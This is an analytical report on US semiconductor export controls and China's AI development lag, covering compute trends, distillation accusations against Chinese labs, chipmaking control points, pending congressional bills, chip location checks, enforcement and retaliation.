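Followers also avoid many of the leader's mistakes. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. It didn't publish how it trained them, but other developers now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scores higher on the ECI than OpenAI's first o1-mini, and described its training in a paper. US developers can read that paper and apply its methods with many more chips, so open publication also helps the leader.

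Some people cite prices as evidence of the same trend. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But prices include profit margins and the cost of chips, so they can fall even if training takes as much compute as before.

### What DeepSeek V3 cost

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of a strong model trained with little compute. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train it on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which many commentators compared with the billions that US companies were spending.

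The comparison was wrong because DeepSeek's figure covered only a single successful training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's structure, methods and data. It also excluded salaries and was based on rental prices, which don't reflect what it takes to obtain the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker H20s. That is about 25 times as many as V3's final run used.

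V3 was also closer to the trend than it seemed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should have taken about 3×10^24 FLOP, which is close to what DeepSeek used. V3 outperformed GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers were ahead of the trend. But their H800s, which they bought legally, were as fast at arithmetic as the H100.

### What distillation adds

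In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek used this method to fine-tune smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, beat o1-mini on several benchmarks. It also cost less to train and performed better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a high score.

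US developers say Chinese companies do this to their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

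Chinese officials have dismissed such accusations as groundless. DeepSeek said in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on another model's output, but that some web pages in its data contained answers from OpenAI's models. This is plausible for pretraining, but it doesn't cover what DeepSeek did in later stages of training. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in attributing a cheaper rival's success to theft.

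The reported volumes are large for fine-tuning but tiny for pretraining. If exchanges average 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. A developer still needs chips to build a good base model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could hardly account for a whole model's capabilities. However, Anthropic said some of them used Claude to grade answers, which can improve reinforcement learning more than the same amount of ordinary text.

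Copying has other limits. A developer can imitate only models it can query, so distillation alone leaves it behind by at least the time since the last US release. It receives text rather than weights, and US developers usually hide the full reasoning. It also learns little about questions nobody asked. US developers block many requests for exploits, which would leave few examples to copy and could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for leading US models, and suggests distillation as a reason for the gap.

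In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judges that K3 is about six months behind overall, and further behind in pretraining than in post-training. Distillation would likely produce this pattern, since copied answers mostly improve post-training. But *On Kimi K3* also says that copying is far from a full explanation. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than earlier Chinese models, and its unofficial ECI score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there is no sudden jump for distillation to explain. Earlier models on that trend may also have benefited from distillation, however.

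GLM-5.3 is harder to interpret. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from post-training on the same base model. Zhipu could have achieved those gains with its own reinforcement learning, copied examples, or both.

### Do close models mean the controls have failed?

When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. Critics of export controls conclude more broadly that if China is only months behind after four years of restrictions, denying it chips can't achieve much.

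This argument assumes that the restrictions kept the chips out, but often they didn't. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were sold legally, and later models may have been trained partly on smuggled or rented ones. Chips also last for years, so a rule that stops new purchases takes time to affect the models. A short lag behind US models is therefore better evidence that the restrictions leaked and were slow to take effect than that chips matter little.

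The critics have a stronger case if the aim is to keep China from getting a particular capability. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits within months, and anyone can download its weights. Against that kind of danger, a six-month lag does little beyond giving people time to fix software.

### What a shortage of chips limits

Defenders of the controls reply that labs need chips for much more than final training runs. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek. By that estimate, DeepSeek has the equivalent of at most 50,000 B300s, or about 114,000 H100s. If it stopped all other work, it could complete a run of Grok 4's size in a little over four months at 40% utilisation. OpenAI could do the same run in about five weeks with a tenth of its chips and continue experimenting with the rest.

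Chinese lab leaders also describe a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of what his team had. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US developers within three to five years at 20% or less. At the same event, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap might be widening despite China's successes with open models. These leaders have a reason to stress the shortage, since they want more chips and state support, but they also have investors to reassure, which gives them a reason to play it down.

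Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training compute. V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. A year later, DeepSeek said it had spent more than 10% as much compute on V3.2's post-training as on its pretraining. The company also attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world to its smaller total training compute.

A shortage may also show up in the cost of serving users. In May, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reports that by December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. Scarce chips would raise Chinese prices, but so would a model that needs more tokens per task, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

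The lag has not grown steadily since 2023, even though US companies bought far more chips than Chinese ones. If compute mattered this much, one might have expected it to. CAISI reported a shorter lag in July than in May, and UK AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed since 2025. The widening on Artificial Analysis's index is the first clear sign of a growing lag, and it covers only a few weeks. The case for a growing gap therefore rests more on the known benefits of compute than on any measured trend in the models.

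### Whether AI-run research makes compute more valuable

AI systems that do research could change this, because a laboratory needs chips both to run them and to carry out the experiments they propose. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, the amount of work AI agents did each day for the average researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. A company with 36 times as many chips could run 36 times as many agents, though the extra agents would be less useful if they repeated each other's work or had to wait to run experiments.

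The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI measure how much work AI does, not how much faster methods improve as a result. Suppose that AI-run research does speed up progress in methods, and that Chinese developers learn each new method with a delay of d years. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year, the earlier formula becomes

lag in years = (ln k + d × ln a) / ln(5a).

If US companies have ten times as much compute as Chinese companies and keep their methods secret for six months, China's lag is 12.6 months with threefold yearly progress and 10.6 months with tenfold progress. Although the lag is shorter with tenfold progress, the US advantage in effective compute is 32-fold instead of 17-fold, because more progress happens each month. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the gap has fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". With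 tenfold progress and a year of secrecy, the lag would rise to about 14 months.

AI-run research could also help the follower. Open Chinese models can run experiments too, and a discovery that cuts the compute needed for training helps laboratories with few chips the most, provided they learn of it.

### Estimating the lag without controls

Nobody can observe how far behind China would be if the United States had never restricted chips. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first broad rules. The formula gives a rough estimate instead. If the controls have halved the compute in Chinese training runs, they account for about three months of the lag. If they have cut it to a fifth, they account for about seven months, or roughly all of it. But the size of the cut is itself a guess, because it depends on what Chinese buyers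 and Beijing would have done without the controls.

Prices are indirect evidence of the cut. Chinese buyers pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, and sometimes more, which shows that they want more chips than they can get. The markup doesn't measure how much better their models would be with more chips.

The French developer Mistral faces no export controls and can buy any Nvidia chip, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on the ECI, compared with 139 for DeepSeek's R1 four months earlier. Access to chips is not enough to keep a company near the frontier, which also takes money, researchers and customers. China has more of all three than France does, so a Chinese industry with free access to chips might be much closer to the United States than Mistral is, and perhaps closer than China's industry is now.

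Sudden changes in supply are more informative, especially when they affect some companies and not others. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips in 2025 probably delayed it by months, though outsiders can't separate that delay from the effects of its other problems. The November 2026 rule on rented chips could provide a cleaner test. If BIS refuses most licences after 17 February 2027, companies that rent heavily abroad, such as ByteDance, will lose far more compute than those that train mainly in China. An analyst could then compare how far each group's models trail the US frontier before and after that date, allowing several months for models already in training.

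## Choosing which supplies to deny, and at what cost

A control reduces Chinese chip production most when it restricts the input in shortest supply, which in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If SMIC lost half its estimated advanced capacity, it would need only about a quarter of the rest to make the logic dies for a million Ascend 950s a year, even at a yield of 16%. If CXMT and XMC lost half the HBM output that Epoch AI estimates they have, Huawei could build 120,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000.

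### Comparing the control points

The ideal supply to deny is one that China would miss quickly and couldn't replace, that smugglers couldn't hide, and that few other governments would have to agree to withhold. No supply meets all four conditions. The times in the table are rough estimates of how long a new control would take to reduce the computing power available in China.

| Item | Time to take effect | Can China replace it? | Is evasion easy to detect? | Other governments that matter most |
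|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Years | Not before 2030 | Yes | Netherlands |
| DUV machines and other tools | Two years or more | Partly | Hard once a tool is in China | Netherlands, Japan |
| Parts and servicing | Months to a year | Partly | Hard | Netherlands, Japan |
| HBM | About a year, longer with a stockpile | Barely, so far | Hard, since couriers can carry it | South Korea |
| Design software | A year or more | Partly | Very hard | Germany |
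| Finished chips | Months | Partly | Moderately hard | Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Remote access | Days to months | With smuggled or Chinese chips | Hard, since users can hide behind resellers | Malaysia, Japan |

HBM does well on the first two tests, but keeping it scarce also requires slowing CXMT, which was not on the Entity List as of spring 2026. The worldwide memory shortage has made listing the company more awkward. The House Select Committee on China says that Qualcomm, Dell and HP have begun approving CXMT as a supplier. A listing would restrict what American companies sell to CXMT. It wouldn't restrict their purchases, but it could reduce the output they hope to buy.

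Denying China design software requires the least help from allies, since two of the three main suppliers are American. But anyone can copy a program without shipping anything. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university through front companies. Pirated copies must be even harder to find than a supplier's own illegal sales.

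The routes also affect one another. Tang and Tran expect that if renting chips abroad becomes harder, Chinese companies will try to buy or smuggle more of them, and that if legal imports grow, demand for rented chips may fall. Closing one route therefore usually removes less computing power than that route supplied. Adding up the separate effects of several controls can understate their combined effect, since closing all the routes leaves buyers no alternative.

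### Why the EUV ban held and the DUV limits leaked

The ban on EUV machines worked because one government could enforce it against one company before China owned any. ASML's EUV machines cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to AEI, and *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes them as the size of a bus. ASML installs and maintains them, so it would be very hard to divert one without the company noticing. The ban also covered all of China, so nobody had to work out which factory was the real customer.

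The United States and its allies mostly restricted DUV machines by company, factory and model, so an unlisted factory could buy a machine for older chips and use it to make 7-nanometre ones. The allies also moved slowly. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed on limits in January 2023, but the Dutch government did not extend its controls to some of the relevant machines until September 2024. AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion DUV machines, the most capable type, in 2024.

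A countrywide ban on DUV machines could no longer succeed as the EUV ban did, because China already has the machines. *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) estimates that China relies on 343 of them for advanced chips. The remaining leverage is over their maintenance. According to AEI, the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. Ending this maintenance would affect Chinese output much sooner than ending sales, but factories could turn to second-hand parts and outside engineers, as some already have.

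Chiu argues that foreign servicing also helps China develop its own immersion machines faster. Chinese chipmakers may receive one of these machines before the end of 2026, but it is not ready for production. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that SMIC has tested a machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. Its makers rate it for 28-nanometre chips and hope to reach 7 nanometres by exposing layers repeatedly. So DUV machines are easier to replace than EUV ones, though China would still have to go from a test machine to a fleet of hundreds.

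Buyers could also import a machine in pieces. AEI takes this risk seriously but would still control whole machines first, since assembling one from separately bought parts is much slower and harder.

### Why tool controls take years to show

Denying China chips limits its computing power within about three months, the usual delay between a chip's sale and its operation. Controls on chipmaking tools take much longer to have an effect. Engineers need months to install a machine and adjust the process. A wafer then takes about five months to become a finished chip, the chip takes another three to start work, and a large training run takes three more. A ban on new tools in January 2027 would therefore hardly affect any model released before the middle of 2028.

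Even then, the ban would only slow growth, because the existing machines would keep running. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. Stopping all tool deliveries could prevent at most the extra 20,000, and probably less, since some of the tools for the expansion are surely in China already.

The EUV ban shows that denying a supply can take years to have much effect. The Dutch government withheld the machines from China in 2019, but SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. TSMC had also first made such chips without EUV, so the ban did little to hold China back until it tried to make more advanced ones. The effect is now clear in SMIC's transistor density, which is half that of TSMC's N3P.

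Chip controls take effect quickly, but their effect also fades quickly once they are lifted. If Washington dropped them, Nvidia could ship hundreds of thousands of chips within months, whereas a Chinese foundry that received its first EUV machine tomorrow would need years to learn to use it. A government that wants to limit training in 2027 has to deny chips, HBM and rentals, while one that cares about 2030 has to deny chipmaking tools now, long before anyone can see whether doing so worked.

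### The bills before Congress

Four bills would tighten the controls. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. Legislators attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House version contains three of the four.

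| Bill | Main effect | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have a mechanism that helps detect smuggling | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Applies tool controls to China as a whole and presses allies to do the same | In the defence bill, reportedly weakened |
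| SCALE Act | Ties export limits to what China can make itself | Apparently left out |

The House could vote within days, but the bill would then need Senate approval and the president's signature. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from the same annual bill. The new measures gained support after Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive in late November, faced hostile questions in Congress about smuggling. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly supported them before 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

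*美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (부산일보, South Korea, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's text. The Commerce Department would have to refuse all licences for chips above a performance limit, which it could not change for 18 months. Sales of weaker controlled chips to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of sales of the same chip to American customers, and Congress would see each licence at least 15 days before approval. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips and applies a 50% cap to the H200, so these provisions would barely change what China gets in 2027. They would mainly stop the president from suddenly loosening the policy, as happened with the H20.

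The bill also requires licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies. That would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule even if the separate Remote Access Security Act fails.

The MATCH Act would change more, though later. It covers ASML's immersion DUV lithography machines, as well as advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding, which joins dies with heat and pressure. Manufacturers use thermocompression to stack HBM, and Huawei needs hybrid bonding to stack logic dies, so the bonding machines may matter as much as the lithography machines. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to write the rules. If allies did not adopt similar rules, the United States would extend its own controls to their equipment.

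Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt. McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the tool provisions are weaker than those in the original bill. An earlier version would also have banned servicing, but accounts of the new text don't mention that ban.

The 150 days would give Chinese companies another chance to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could buy 37 more in that time, adding about a tenth to the 343 they have. ASML may not be able to deliver that many so quickly, but Samsung was able to rush HBM sales through before the December 2024 deadline with a month's notice.

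Under the SCALE Act, China could not import advanced American chips unless it could make comparable ones in large numbers. The idea is to sell China only what it would have anyway. The limit would depend on an estimate of Chinese production, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to 805,000. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to favour the higher estimates.

### How chip location checks would work

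The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The usual proposal is a location check based on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

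A chip in Singapore can answer a nearby server within 2 milliseconds, which proves it is within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer without extracting the key.

Real networks are slower than this, and cables don't run straight. Tang and Tran report that early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Hanoi, which is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border, or in a city on the other side. Nvidia has developed software that shows which country a chip is in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips. The company says it can't use the software to switch chips off.

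Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China, and many are older models that the software doesn't cover. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip. Investigators would see that it had stopped reporting, but chips in secure data centres, in storage or under repair would stop reporting too. If 1% of 5 million exported chips stopped for innocent reasons, investigators would have to look into 50,000 of them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so the check does nothing about rentals.

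Buyers may also try to tamper with the chips. The House Select Committee on China cites a Reuters report in which an American official said that DeepSeek held restricted Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would likely remove technical signs of their use. The official was talking about hiding which chips had trained a model, but a company that does this has the same reason to defeat a location check.

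The checks also carry a commercial risk. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Buyers in friendly countries might object too, since the Busan Ilbo notes that the requirement could cover chips bought by South Korean companies. Tang and Tran's working group thought location checks were most useful for deciding which cases to investigate, not for proving diversion. That seems right, and it means the value of the checks depends on having enough investigators.

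### What BIS can enforce

In 2024, BIS had about 600 employees and a $191 million budget to license and police American exports of all products with both civilian and military uses. One officer reportedly handled checks for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The committee proposal in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise the budget to $414.2 million. BIS has also faced proposed cuts, which members of both parties opposed, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

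More money would help most outside mainland China. On the mainland, inspectors may still wait months for permission to visit. A company can move a rack of servers in a day, so inspection by appointment is a poor way to check where chips are. Lithography machines can't easily be moved in that time, but inspectors may miss upgrades and forbidden servicing. Tang and Tran suggest that intelligence agencies may now be better placed than BIS to support enforcement.

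The government has tried to make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that fines are rising while official training for exporters has slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes less contact with industry. Less training and contact could weaken detection further, because BIS relies on exporters to spot suspicious customers, and small companies may not know what to look for.

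Fines alone may not deter smugglers. In one case, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, a profit of about $53 million. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction, or $206 million here. If investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, as Epoch AI assumes, and BIS always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is roughly $52 million, slightly less than the profit. Prison sentences and confiscated goods add to the deterrent, but mainly for people within reach of American courts.

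Nvidia can detect some diversion more easily than BIS can, because customers need its support and software. According to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026), the company expanded its export-control programmes shortly before Huang testified. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the sales, which is a reason for someone else to check the results.

### Did the controls build up Huawei?

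Many critics, including Huang, argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. TrendForce's figures also show foreign suppliers losing market share in 2026, though the drop is much smaller. Companies that once bought Nvidia chips now pay Huawei, report faults in its software and adapt their models to its hardware.

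Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before they were imposed. The Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Hoover Institution cites a goal of meeting 70% of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, which an official statement in 2019 raised to 80% by 2030. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed, so American policy explains only part of Nvidia's fall.

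China missed its target date for DUV machines. Until the controls, its best companies had little reason to help the government meet its targets, since Huawei had its chips made at TSMC and Chinese factories preferred foreign tools. The controls gave these companies a commercial interest in the government's goal. That effect is probably strongest in chipmaking equipment, where Chinese suppliers are quickly gaining market share at home.

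The objection is weaker for AI chips than it looks from the market shares. Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, so keeping Nvidia out lets Huawei charge more but barely increases the number of chips it ships in the short run. The extra profit can pay for research and factories, which may matter by 2030. Huawei's chip output in 2026 still provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

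Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, described imports as a step toward self-reliance, saying in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If other officials and executives share that view, selling more chips to China would speed up its AI work now without making it give up on Huawei.

### Lost sales, retaliation and allies

Chip controls currently cost American companies less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Memory and foundry capacity limit how many chips Nvidia can make, so it can sell other customers most of the chips China doesn't buy. The cost would grow if demand outside China weakened. Toolmakers depend more on China. The Dutch company ASML sold nearly $12 billion there in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, according to AEI, so a DUV ban would cost the Netherlands much more than the United States.

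The Dutch government has called the MATCH Act unacceptable because it extends American rules beyond American borders. Washington can apply pressure, since ASML's light sources come from its California subsidiary, Cymer, and the foreign direct product rule can cover machines that use American technology. AEI recommends this only as a last resort. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) point out that ASML also gives Europe leverage. If the Dutch government felt bullied, it could enforce the rules slowly or interpret them narrowly, and the EUV ban has depended on its cooperation since 2019.

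China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

The clearest link to the chip controls came that autumn, when China announced much broader licensing for rare earths ten days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule. The new rules included case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. China also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their new rules, so China had in effect used its export controls to get the Affiliates Rule suspended.

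Retaliation is therefore a real drawback of new controls, and it can undermine the controls themselves. It's hard to predict how much retaliation the defence bill would provoke, because Beijing was also responding to tariffs in 2025. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China had already condemned the three chip measures in July. AEI, which wants tougher tool controls, thinks retaliation is likely. New mines and refineries outside China would weaken the threat, but they take years to build, about as long as tool controls take to work.

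### Whether denial makes the rivalry more dangerous

Some critics object to the controls because they do slow China. A government that expects to fall further behind in a technology it considers decisive may take greater risks before the gap widens. The argument is most worrying for Taiwan, because the less China gets from TSMC's factories, the less it loses if a war destroys them. Controls may also make it harder to negotiate limits on dangerous AI, since they give each side more reason to hide its chips and distrust the other's motives.

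Supporters reply that a lead gives American developers time to deal with safety problems, and that Washington could offer access to chips in a negotiation. But the lead won't improve safety if those developers use the time to race one another, and offering chips works only if Washington is willing to sell them.

The evidence doesn't show whether the controls have made a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. China hasn't attacked since Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, but an attack would have been unlikely even if the controls had raised the risk slightly. Chinese models also trail by only months, which doesn't look like a permanent defeat. The concern is stronger for controls that also cut off ordinary phone and computer chips, because they would remove more of what China still gains from peace with Taiwan.

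### Signs that a control is working

Chip prices respond fastest, but a worldwide shortage raises them everywhere, so the useful figure is the ratio of the price in China to the price elsewhere. In October 2026, an H200 in China cost roughly twice what Nvidia probably charges. Beijing's refusal to admit licensed chips also raises the ratio, so it measures the combined effect of US and Chinese policy. A falling ratio could mean that smuggling has increased, or only that buyers now want newer chips.

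Design compromises can show which inputs a company lacks. Huawei shrank the Ascend 950's logic dies and gave the 950PR slower memory, probably because of low yields and scarce HBM. But the same choices can make sense without export controls. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses cheaper memory instead of HBM. A compromise is stronger evidence of a shortage when the company drops it as soon as supply improves.

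Model delays are closer to what the controls are meant to achieve, but they are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips probably delayed its R2 model, but software faults or a change of plan can also delay a model. A model released on time doesn't prove that the controls failed, because its developer may have made it smaller, rented chips abroad or copied answers from an American model. Training compute, where developers publish it, is a better guide than the release date.

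Changes in sourcing show where buyers have met an obstacle. When Huawei tells clients to find their own HBM, it is evidently short of memory. When Chinese factories buy more domestic tools, the reason may be American controls, official pressure to buy Chinese or better Chinese products. Trade figures around a deadline are especially misleading. If the MATCH Act passes, China's imports of DUV machines may jump in early 2027 and collapse in the summer. The controls would appear to be working, even though factories would still be installing the machines they had just bought.
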